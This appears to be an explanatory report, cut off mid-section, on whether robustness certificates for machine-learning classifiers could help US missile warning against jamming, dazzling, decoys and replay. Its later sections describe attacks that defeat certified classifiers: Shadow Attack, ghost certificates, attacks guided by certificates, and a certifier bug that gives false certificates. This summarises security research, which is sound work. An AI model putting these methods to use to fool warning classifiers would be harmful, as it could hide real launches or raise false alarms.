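# Certified robustness and physical sensor deception in missile warning

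## How missile warning works and what a robustness certificate is

Missile warning means detecting ballistic missile launches and reporting them to the people who may have to respond. The United States does this with infrared satellites, ground radars, processing software and crews on permanent watch. The sensors also pick up many things that are not missiles, so much of the work is separating missiles from everything else. Software has long done part of this sorting, and the Space Force wants machine-learning classifiers to do more of it. These programs learn from labeled examples to assign new data to a category, such as "real" or "false".

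A carefully chosen small change to a classifier's input can often flip the label, even when a person would notice no difference. A robustness certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that the label stays the same for every input in a stated, usually small, set around it. An adversary can deceive a missile-warning system by jamming a radar, flying decoys, dazzling a satellite with a laser or feeding in recorded signals, and none of these methods has to be subtle. Whether a certificate helps against them depends on where in the warning chain the deception acts and exactly what the proof covers.

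### Following a launch

A missile's exhaust is hot enough to stand out in infrared light from tens of thousands of kilometers away, and a satellite of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) is normally the first American equipment to detect a launch. The military calls such sensors overhead persistent infrared, or OPIR, because they monitor continuously for the heat of rocket exhaust. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System*, a fact sheet from March 2023, describes two sensors on each of the main satellites. A scanner sweeps the Earth around the clock for launches that could threaten the United States itself. A "step-starer" points at chosen regions and returns to them quickly, which suits it to detecting shorter-range missiles in a war zone. The satellites process some data on board and report the events they detect, but they also transmit the raw data so that software on the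 ground can analyze the same scene.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* lists six of these satellites in geosynchronous orbit, two sensors on host satellites in highly elliptical orbits, and two more in reserve. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the last two satellites of the older Defense Support Program, which began launching in 1970, went to a graveyard orbit in September 2026. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, had the first satellite of a successor system, Next-Generation OPIR, built and available for launch in January 2026. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) examines another set that the Space Development Agency is developing for low orbit.

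The data come down to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, with backup sites elsewhere. There, software links successive detections into tracks, each treated as one possible missile. The Space Force is replacing this software under its FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) program. Space Operations Command announced that the squadron at Buckley accepted the program's new data-processing software on September 23, 2025. Space Systems Command credits that software, written by SciTec, with better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. Neither announcement mentions machine learning. In April 2025, Space Systems Command and its operators brought mobile ground stations into service to keep the data flowing under attack.

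A ground radar can detect the missile only after it rises above the radar's horizon, which for an intercontinental missile happens minutes after the infrared detection. The first American early-warning radars, built around 1960, gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. The main radars today are the five Upgraded Early Warning Radars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World* places them in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, and describes a plan to convert them and three other old radars from analog to digital operation. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* fact sheet, each of the five covers between 240 and 360 degrees and tracks satellites as well as missiles. A newer radar at Clear, Alaska, the Long Range Discrimination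 Radar, is meant to distinguish the lethal objects in a missile attack from the harmless ones that travel with them. Combat Forces Command accepted it for missile warning on December 4, 2025.

A crew at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command, then correlates the infrared and radar reports, works out the characteristics of the apparent attack and makes a recommendation to NORAD's commander. The commander assesses whether North America is under attack and warns both governments. Regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, makes the assessment if one of them cannot.

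### Detection, discrimination and notification

Much of what the public knows about these procedures comes from one document, SI 534-16, an instruction that STRATCOM issued in September 2011 and released with redactions in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, examines its 111 pages in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (2026). He cautions that STRATCOM may have since replaced the instruction, though he thinks the basic design still holds.

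STRATCOM divides warning into three roles. Detection means identifying a relevant event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, against a background that includes the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means analyzing features such as the missile's location and direction to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not. Missile-defense engineers use the same word for telling warheads from decoys, which is the purpose of the new Alaskan radar. Notification means sending the results, including the who, what, when and where, to command centers by computer or voice.

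Each role has a rate of anomalous reports. STRATCOM treats the relation between the two as adjustable, but says the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". A more sensitive setting misses fewer launches but produces more false reports from glare.

The United States sets that threshold differently for different missiles. Strategic warning concerns attacks that could bring a nuclear response. STRATCOM allows "little room for error" in these reports, which must be timely, accurate and unambiguous. Theater warning concerns shorter-range missiles aimed at forces or allies in a region. These missiles arrive so soon that commanders there have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning. Despite the name, this means that reports go out as fast as possible and commanders accept that more of them will be false. The difference is reasonable, since a false theater report may send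 soldiers to a shelter unnecessarily, while a false strategic report goes to a president who has minutes to decide about nuclear weapons. Yet both kinds of warning draw on the same satellites and the same control station, which releases theater data over one network and strategic data over another. A classifier installed at the shared stage would have to serve two groups of users who tolerate different errors.

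STRATCOM's procedures for theater crews show what errors it expects. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to release a missile report. In a crisis the site commander may drop the second action. The instruction names the errors that can still occur: a "false report" of a missile that never flew, a "mission failure" when an operator does not release a report of a real missile, a "double release" that reports one missile as two, and a report that gives the wrong missile type.

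For strategic warning, the main safeguard is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two sensor types that rely on different physics, normally infrared and radar. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds may look like a plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes the rule as requiring two different information sources to confirm an incoming missile before the United States would launch in retaliation. Dual phenomenology is different from stereo coverage, which STRATCOM also wants in regional theaters and in which two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles. Stereo coverage improves the estimate of where the missile is, but both satellites rely on heat, so a false heat source could mislead both. STRATCOM's instruction rates each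 sensor type "green" when it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come, so even when both types are green, some places may be covered by only one.

Hayes is struck by how often the instruction demands "unambiguous" information. Real information is usually degraded, and he calls it "misleading if not delusional" to base procedures and decisions on the assumption that it will not be. A mathematical guarantee would understandably appeal to an organization with that requirement.

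### Where machine learning enters

The clearest public example is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a project that won an internal Space Systems Command competition in 2022. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The new software compares dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and labels the track real or false as the data arrive. The article also reports that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software cut the false ones by 80 percent and discarded no real event.

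The two Space Force figures, 6,500 events a month and 1,200 false events for each real one, probably count different things. Together they would imply only about five real events a month worldwide, but Hayes cites an estimate of six to 20 missiles in a single uneventful shift at Buckley. The ratio may have been measured at an earlier stage of processing, before other software removed the obvious false events.

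The study's perfect record on real events is also hard to assess because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks. If the study used the operational ratio, 100,000 tracks would have contained only about 83 real ones. A filter that makes no mistakes in 83 trials could still have a true miss rate as high as 3.6 percent (by a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about three divided by the number of trials). The developers may well have used many more real tracks, which would make the result much stronger. In either case, they drew on operational logs, and Sodders describes no test in which somebody tried to make a missile look like a false track.

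Accounts also differ on what the software does with a doubtful track. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that operators never see most of them. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told C4ISRNET that it would mark a track as probably not a real missile but still present it to the operator for a decision. In that case, an adversary who fools the software must still fool a person, whereas if the software removes doubtful tracks, a missile that passes for a false one may never reach anyone's screen.

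The software was due to be accepted by the end of March 2025, in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025. In *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, Reim also expected the SBIRS ground stations to use it operationally that year. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public notice that it entered service. It may be running without an announcement, or the Space Force may have delayed it or made it part of something else.

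In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to fuse video, satellite images, radar feeds and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two, and alerts should carry confidence scores. The workflow could have an analyst approve each step, have a person only supervise, or be fully automated. Companies must show that their software is faster and more accurate than existing systems. None of the requirements Peck reports addresses an enemy who tampers with the inputs. Confidence scores do not protect against such tampering, because they are only the software's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and a well-made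 deception can raise them.

### Perturbations, norms and certificates

Proving anything about tampering requires a way to measure it. A perturbation is the data that reached the classifier minus the data an undisturbed sensor would have recorded. For example, if an undisturbed sensor would have recorded brightnesses of 10, 20 and 30 for a three-pixel image, and the classifier receives 13, 20 and 26, the perturbation is (3, 0, −4).

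There are several reasonable ways to say how big that is, and mathematicians call them norms. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, here the square root of 9 + 0 + 16, which is 5. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 4. The L0 norm counts the values that changed, here 2. (Strictly, L0 is not a norm in the mathematician's sense, but everyone in the field calls it one.) Different attacks look large or small depending on the choice:

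| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 3 | about 3.5 | 2 |

For real images, these norms can differ greatly. If every pixel of a 100-by-100 image brightens by one unit, the L-infinity norm of the change is 1, the L2 norm is 100 and the L0 norm is 10,000.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, for instance that the attacker can change any number of pixels, each by at most two units. A certificate's equivalent is its perturbation set, the changes that the proof covers. Usually this set is a ball, which contains every perturbation up to a certain size, called the certified radius, in a chosen norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certifiable networks, defines a classifier *f* as robust at input *x* with radius *r* if *f*(*x*′)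 = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*. A certificate is a radius greater than zero for which a program can establish that this holds. Some methods find this radius by bounding how fast the network's scores can change, others by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

Suppose the undisturbed three-pixel image has a certified radius of 4.5. Under the L-infinity norm, the proof covers the first and third perturbations in the table, but under L2 it covers only the third. The radius is therefore meaningless without the norm. The certificate guarantees the label against an attacker only if the attacker's changes lie inside the perturbation set. Changes outside the set may or may not flip the label, and neither result would contradict the certificate.

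In service, the classifier never receives the undisturbed image, so it computes the certificate around the data that arrived. The certificate is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If the perturbation was smaller than the radius, the undisturbed data would have received the same label. But nobody in the command center can measure the perturbation without the undisturbed data, so a limit on its size has to come from another source, such as knowledge of what a jammer or a laser can physically do.

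False Track Reduction labels tracks by features such as speed and altitude, so a certificate for software like it might limit changes in those features rather than in pixels. An L2 ball would then add squared kilometers per second to squared kilometers, which makes sense only after someone decides how large a change in speed counts as equal to a given change in altitude. The certificate also would not bound how far a disturbance at the satellite could move the features, because the proof would start from the features themselves.

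### Stable is not the same as correct

Brau and colleagues distinguish between being robust and being certifiable. A classifier may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. Another may come with a proof for every input, but with certified radii so small that they hardly matter.

The second distinction, which matters more for missile warning, is that a certificate establishes that a label is stable but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if the classifier is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighborhood. To certify correctness, the model would need access to the true label when it makes its decision, and they know of no method that comes close to this.

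If solar glare produces a track and the classifier labels it a launch, the certificate may be large and valid, but it proves only that slightly different glare would also have been labeled a launch. The opposite error, in which the software labels a real missile a false track and the attack is missed, is as bad, and that label can also have a valid certificate.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is a sound way to compare classifiers, but calculating it requires the correct label for every test input. Nobody at Buckley has the correct label for a new track, so certified accuracy can't establish whether the classifier has labeled that track correctly. How well the test results apply depends on how closely the track resembles the test data, and an adversary has a strong incentive to make it different.

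### Four kinds of deception

Jamming sends radio energy into a radar receiver, either to bury the real echoes in noise or to create false ones. Dazzling uses a laser or other bright source to saturate part or all of an optical sensor's view. Both act on the sensor while it is measuring.

A decoy is a real object or heat source made to look like a missile or warhead, or to disguise a warhead as something else. The sensor may accurately report what is in front of it. Replay happens after the sensor, when an intruder feeds the system genuine data, recorded or prepared earlier, as if they were current.

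There appears to be no published certificate for a missile-warning classifier against any of the four, or even against the small perturbations that certificates normally cover. Classified work may exist. Outsiders would at least need to run the model to compute a certificate, and the military does not publish its classifiers or training data. Any estimate of what a certificate could do for missile warning therefore has to use radii from classifiers built for other data, mostly ordinary photographs, and compare them with what is publicly known about jammers, lasers and decoys.

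## How certificates are proved and how attackers have exploited them

Nearly every published certificate comes from one of three families of methods. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and picks the most common label. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast the classifier's scores can change. Bound propagation calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take. All three prove that a label is stable, but they use different norms, need very different amounts of computation and apply to different kinds of network.

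### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, called the "base" classifier. The program makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma). The base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label is the answer. This procedure is itself a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier.

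The vote is stable because the noise is large compared with the perturbation. If an attacker moves the input a short distance, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so most of the votes must stay the same. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how far the input can move before the vote could change.

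Suppose a base classifier labels inputs "real" or "false", and it labels a random noisy copy of an input "real" with probability *p*, which is more than one half. An attacker then shifts the input by a perturbation of L2 size *d*. The worst case is the classifier that loses the most "real" votes after the shift, among all those that gave "real" with probability *p* before it. Cohen and colleagues used an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about telling two probability distributions apart, to show that this classifier divides the input space along a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, which reduces the problem to one dimension.

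Write Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse. For a share *p* of the copies to fall on the "real" side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the input. After the shift it lies only σΦ⁻¹(*p*) − *d* away, and the share of "real" votes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ).

This is above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). The certified radius is therefore

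*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. A perturbation of size 1.0 could cut the "real" vote to 63 percent at worst, which is still a majority, but one of size 1.5 could cut it to 25 percent. The radius depends strongly on the size of the majority. At the same noise level, a majority of 60 percent gives a radius of 0.13, 90 percent gives 0.64 and 99.9 percent gives 1.55.

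The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it works for networks too complicated to analyze. The certified radius cannot be made larger than *R* without more information, because for any larger perturbation, there is some base classifier with the same vote share whose smoothed label would change.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its share of the vote. They then replaced the observed share with a lower confidence bound. The sampling error rate α (alpha) is the largest allowed probability that misleading noise makes the program return too large a radius. Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.001. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote "real", the bound is about 0.989 and the radius falls from 1.163 to 1.145. If the program uses only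 1,000 copies and 990 vote "real", the radius falls to about 0.99.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all *n* copies agree, the true probability may be a little below one, and the best lower bound is α^(1/*n*). For α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, that bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Researchers usually round this to 4σ. Using a hundred times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 4.8σ. The limit applies even to a classifier that gives every input the same label and so has an infinite true radius.

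α applies to each certificate separately, so errors could add up in a busy system. If every one of the 6,500 potential missile events that Space Force personnel track in a month received a certificate at α = 0.001, as many as six or seven a month could be invalid on average. Lowering α to one in a million would fix this and reduce the ceiling only to about 3.6σ.

The working classifier sometimes abstains, which is a more awkward problem. It votes over a limited sample of copies and gives no answer if the winning label is not clearly ahead. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay inside the certified radius and still push the vote close to even, which forces frequent abstentions. The theorem remains true because the label never flips, but an attacker who wants to delay a missile report may be satisfied with no label. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius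 within which the winner must lead by a set margin.

Increasing the noise level σ allows a larger radius but also hides the object the classifier must recognize. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labeled 67 percent of images correctly with σ = 0.25 and 44 percent with σ = 1. The base classifier must also learn from noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certified accuracy dropped sharply when networks were trained only on clean images.

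Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its threat-identification software to deliver results within five seconds. Since the copies are independent, a system with enough processors could label them all at once, so the obstacle is mainly the cost of the processors.

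Several groups have tried to reduce the computation that certification requires. Lin and colleagues replace most of the noisy runs with a formula, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But their formula treats part of the network as approximately linear near the input, and the confidence bound covers only the sampling that follows. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tune a faster test to replace the full certificate, without training a new network. They guarantee that, over many future inputs, the test approves a flipped label no more than a chosen fraction of the time. They state that this guarantee holds only on average, not for any particular input or class. It also requires the undisturbed inputs to resemble those used for tuning. Relying on an average is a serious weakness for missile warning, because a test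 could meet its average on thousands of false tracks and fail on the one real launch.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A classifier normally computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant, *L*, is the most that the whole list of scores can change, measured in the L2 norm, per unit of change in the input. A perturbation of size *d* can therefore change the scores by at most *Ld*.

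To flip the label, the attacker has to close the margin *M* between the top score and the runner-up. The most efficient way is to lower one and raise the other equally. If the total movement is *Ld*, each score moves by *Ld*/√2, and the gap between them shrinks by √2 × *Ld*. The label is safe as long as this is less than *M*, so

*R* = *M* / (√2 × *L*).

For example, if "real" scores 3.0, "false" scores 1.6 and *L* is 1, the margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is 0.99. Multiplying every score by ten would widen the margin to 14, but it would also raise *L* to 10, so the radius would stay the same. A large margin is therefore little evidence of robustness unless *L* is known.

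The easy way to bound *L* for an ordinary network is to multiply the constants of its layers, which gives a valid bound but usually one that is far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1,024, which would reduce the radius in the example to about 0.001. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. They often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues add that training must reward wide margins, since otherwise the certificates are correct but the radii they certify are close to zero.

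These certificates require much less computation than smoothing, but they restrict the choice of network. The scores and margin come from a single run of the network, without sampling, so α is not needed. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use an attention mechanism that has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks. Software that fuses video, radar and text reports would probably use transformers, so its developers would have to change the design or choose another method.

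*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) shows how much the restrictions shape a network. Image classifiers usually combine neighboring pixels by convolution, which computes a weighted sum over a small window. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its window has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, and the image wraps around at its edges. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may reverse its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts and used orthogonal matrices for the mixing. This made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had fewer than 250 million.

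### Carrying intervals through a network

Bound propagation replaces each input value with an interval and calculates bounds on the possible outputs. It naturally gives certificates in the L-infinity norm, which limits the change in each input value separately.

For example, a tiny network might receive two inputs, 1.0 and 0.5, each of which an attacker can change by up to 0.1. The inputs then lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [0.4, 0.6]. The network has one layer with two units. One subtracts the second input from the first, so its output lies in [0.3, 0.7]. The other adds the inputs, so its output lies in [1.3, 1.7]. Most networks next set negative values to zero, which changes nothing here. The final score is the sum of the two units minus 1.5, and the label is "real" if the score is positive. The score must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so it is always positive and the program issues a certificate.

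If the attacker can change each input by 0.2, the same arithmetic gives a score between −0.3 and 1.3, so the program does not certify the label. The label is still safe, however, because the true score never falls below 0.1. The second input cancels out when the two units are added, which leaves twice the first input minus 1.5. The interval method overestimates the range because it assumes both units can reach their worst values at the same time. In a deep network, such overestimates grow from layer to layer.

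A refusal therefore does not mean that an attack exists. The same is true of smoothing and Lipschitz certificates, which also give a lower limit on the distance to the nearest change of label. Some programs can determine exactly whether an attack exists, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method solves every case quickly. Intermediate methods track some relations between units, which gives tighter bounds than plain intervals but takes more computation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that developers usually add a term to the training objective that rewards tight bounds, and that even then the method works poorly on large networks and detailed images.

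### The same radius in another norm

Researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). On that scale, an L2 radius of 1.16 covers any change to a single pixel, but not a change of two pixels from black to full brightness, which has an L2 size of 1.41.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes per pixel when a disturbance affects the whole frame. If each of a million pixels changes by the same amount, the L2 size of the disturbance is √1,000,000, or 1,000, times that amount. A radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees only 0.00116 per pixel in the L-infinity norm, about a third of one brightness level in a digital photograph with 256 levels. An attacker who shifts every pixel by one full level produces a perturbation of size 3.9, more than three times the certified radius, though nobody would see the difference.

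Converting an L-infinity certificate to an L2 certificate loses just as much. An L-infinity certificate of 8/255 allows every pixel to change by about 3 percent of full brightness, so on a million pixels it covers some perturbations with an L2 size as large as 31. But the largest L2 ball it fully covers has a radius of only 0.03, because an attacker could put the entire change into one pixel. L2 certificates are better suited to a small bright spot, and L-infinity certificates to a faint haze.

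Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer for large images. When the same scene is spread over more pixels, a classifier can tolerate more noise because it can average over neighboring pixels. Doubling the width and height might allow twice the σ and twice the L2 radius, which would keep the guarantee per pixel constant. But this depends on the object growing with the image. A distant missile plume may cover only a few pixels however large the frame is, so the extra pixels would contain only background.

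### What the best classifiers can certify

The following results are all for photographs and use the L2 norm, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten categories, such as airplanes and frogs.

| Classifier | Images | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz-bounded | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
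| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz-bounded | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz-bounded | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz-bounded | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing | ImageNet | 0.14 | not given | 56.1% |

Hu and colleagues hold the records for certified accuracy among Lipschitz-bounded networks. On ImageNet, they beat the previous best by about 8 percentage points at radius 1, using a separate network for each radius. Exact certificates still greatly reduce accuracy, however. BRONet, the 2025 predecessor of these networks, reached 40.7 percent on ImageNet at radius 0.14 with additional synthetic training data, while Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37 percent at radius 1 with smoothing in 2019, on a sample of 500 images.

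The smoothing result from Zargarbashi and colleagues used only 2,000 noisy copies and served as a baseline for their test, which needs less computation, so it is not the best that smoothing can do. Their program certified 70.1 percent of the images, but only 56.1 percent were both certified and correctly labeled. The other 14 percent, about one in five of the certified images, had valid certificates for wrong labels, even though nobody had attacked them.

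These images don't look much like missile-warning data. An infrared sensor records a sequence of frames in which a launch may be a faint moving spot, and a radar records echoes over time. A classifier such as False Track Reduction receives a list of features for each track.

Certified accuracy also depends on the mix of categories in the test data. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each, whereas the Space Force reported about 1,200 false events for every real one. On such data, a program that labeled every track "false" would miss every missile but still be right 99.9 percent of the time. Because its label would never change, its certified accuracy would also be 99.9 percent at any radius. Certified accuracy for missile warning would therefore have to be reported separately for real launches.

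Faint targets also limit what any method could certify. Suppose a plume raises the brightness of four pixels by 5 percent of the full range. The frames with and without the plume then differ by an L2 distance of only 0.1. If a classifier labels both correctly, their certified balls cannot overlap, because an input in both would need two labels. The two radii can therefore add up to at most 0.1. Better training cannot raise this limit unless the classifier gets one of the frames wrong. Radii of 1 are possible for photographs because the objects fill much of the picture. The radius for a dim launch could be ten or more times smaller, depending on how the sensor's readings are scaled.

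### Valid certificates for wrong labels

An ordinary attack looks for the nearest input with a wrong label. Such an input lies close to the boundary between labels, so it has a tiny certificate or none, which a defender could treat as a warning sign. The Shadow Attack, introduced by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) in *Breaking certified defenses*, avoids this by pushing the image deep into the region of a wrong label, where all its neighbors have the same wrong label.

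Against a smoothed classifier, the attack starts with a natural image and generates 400 noisy copies. It measures how far the base classifier is from giving all of them a chosen wrong label, adjusts the image to reduce that distance, and repeats this 300 times. The attack penalizes abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, large shifts in overall color, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently, but it doesn't limit the L2 size of the change. The resulting change is mostly a smooth lightening and darkening, somewhat like a shadow. In one example, the smoothed classifier labeled an altered image of a black swan a "hook" with a large certificate.

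Ghiasi and colleagues compared the average certified radius of natural images with that of the attacked ones:

| Images | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certificates than the natural images at every noise level, so a defender who trusted large certificates more would have been misled. The attack did not achieve this on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, although the paper's text describes the larger radii as a general result. This is possibly because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image, instead of all 999, to save computing time. The attacked images still had certificates, and a rule that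 accepted any radius above 0.3 would have accepted many of them.

The attack also worked against bound propagation. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the larger networks on average certified correct labels for 28.8 percent of natural images and wrong labels for 32.7 percent of attacked images.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, returned to ImageNet, where Shadow Attack had been weakest. Their attack concentrates its changes on regions of the image. They report that people cannot see the changes and that the false label gets a larger certified radius than the original label had. The attack also defeated DensePure, a much stronger smoothed classifier that uses an image-generating model to remove noise from the copies before labeling them. The weak ImageNet results of 2020 were therefore probably due to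 a limitation of the attack and don't show that larger images or better classifiers are safe.

Ghiasi and colleagues say that their attack does not contradict the theorems. The certificate for an attacked image describes the ball around that image, and the natural image lies outside it. The theorems also imply a minimum size for the attacker's perturbation. If the natural image has a certified radius of 0.47 and the attacked one has a different label and a radius of 0.65, the two balls cannot overlap, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least 1.12.

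But an L2 distance of 1.12 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by about five brightness levels out of 255. Researchers originally chose small L2 balls partly as a stand-in for changes that a person would not notice, and Shadow Attack shows that they are a poor one.

How much this matters depends on the threat model. If the attacker can make only perturbations smaller than the radius, as Zargarbashi and colleagues assume, the attacker cannot have changed the label. In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues point out that the label may still be wrong, and that nobody can tell from a certificate whether an attacker has altered the image. The certificate gives only the distance to the nearest change of label, which may be the distance to a successful attack if the image is clean, or the distance back to the correct label if an attacker has already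 altered it.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

An attacker can use a certificate to narrow the search for a successful attack, because it rules out every perturbation smaller than the certified radius. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this to build a two-stage attack in *Et Tu Certifications*. The first stage starts from an image that the model labels correctly. A step within the certified radius cannot change the label, so the attack steps just beyond it in the direction that most weakens the label, and repeats this until the label changes. The new image usually has a certificate too, but for the wrong label. In the second stage, the attack moves back toward the original image by almost the radius of that certificate, which guarantees that the label stays wrong. Repeating this stage makes the perturbation smaller and harder to detect.

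On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attack succeeded on 91 percent of images with a median perturbation of 0.83. PGD, the best standard attack, succeeded on 92 percent with a median of 0.92 and took about four times as long. On ImageNet the difference in medians was much larger, with 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD, but the new attack succeeded on only 63 percent of images, against 82 percent for PGD. Since the medians count only successes, some of the new attack's advantage may come from failing on the harder images.

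These perturbations are also consistent with the theorems. On CIFAR-10, the typical perturbation was 56 percent larger than the certified radius, so the nearest attack on such an image must lie in a fairly narrow range, between the radius and about 1.5 times the radius. Certificates help an attacker less on simpler data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack's perturbations were at least 82 percent larger than the radius.

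Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret and withholding the vote shares, from which anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalog of risks from general-purpose AI, includes the exploitation of certificates. Secrecy should be easy in missile warning, because the military does not publish its classifiers' outputs.

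Shadow Attack and the certification-aware attack also assume that the attacker can set every pixel of the digital image, and can either calculate how the classifier responds to small changes or practice on a similar model. An adversary who can only shine light at a satellite or transmit toward a radar has much less control, so the delicate patterns of an ordinary attack are hard to produce. Shadow Attack's broad, smooth changes in brightness may be easier to imitate with light.

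### When the program is wrong

A theorem protects a system only if the software implements it correctly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler et al. (2025) found that a published program for Lipschitz certificates handled ties incorrectly. When all the scores are equal, the margin and the radius are both zero, but the program certified such inputs as robust.

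An attacker who knows the network can exploit this by searching for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler et al. found such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, and the program certified them at any radius the researchers chose. These certificates were false, unlike the valid ones Shadow Attack obtained. In response, the researchers wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the code meets its specification.

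## Jamming and dazzling compared with certified limits

Even correct certification software cannot certify a radius larger than the classifier's true robust radius. The argument that limited the radii for a faint plume applies to every sensor and classifier. For radar, it gives a limit that engineers can compare directly with a jammer's power.

### A limit for every classifier

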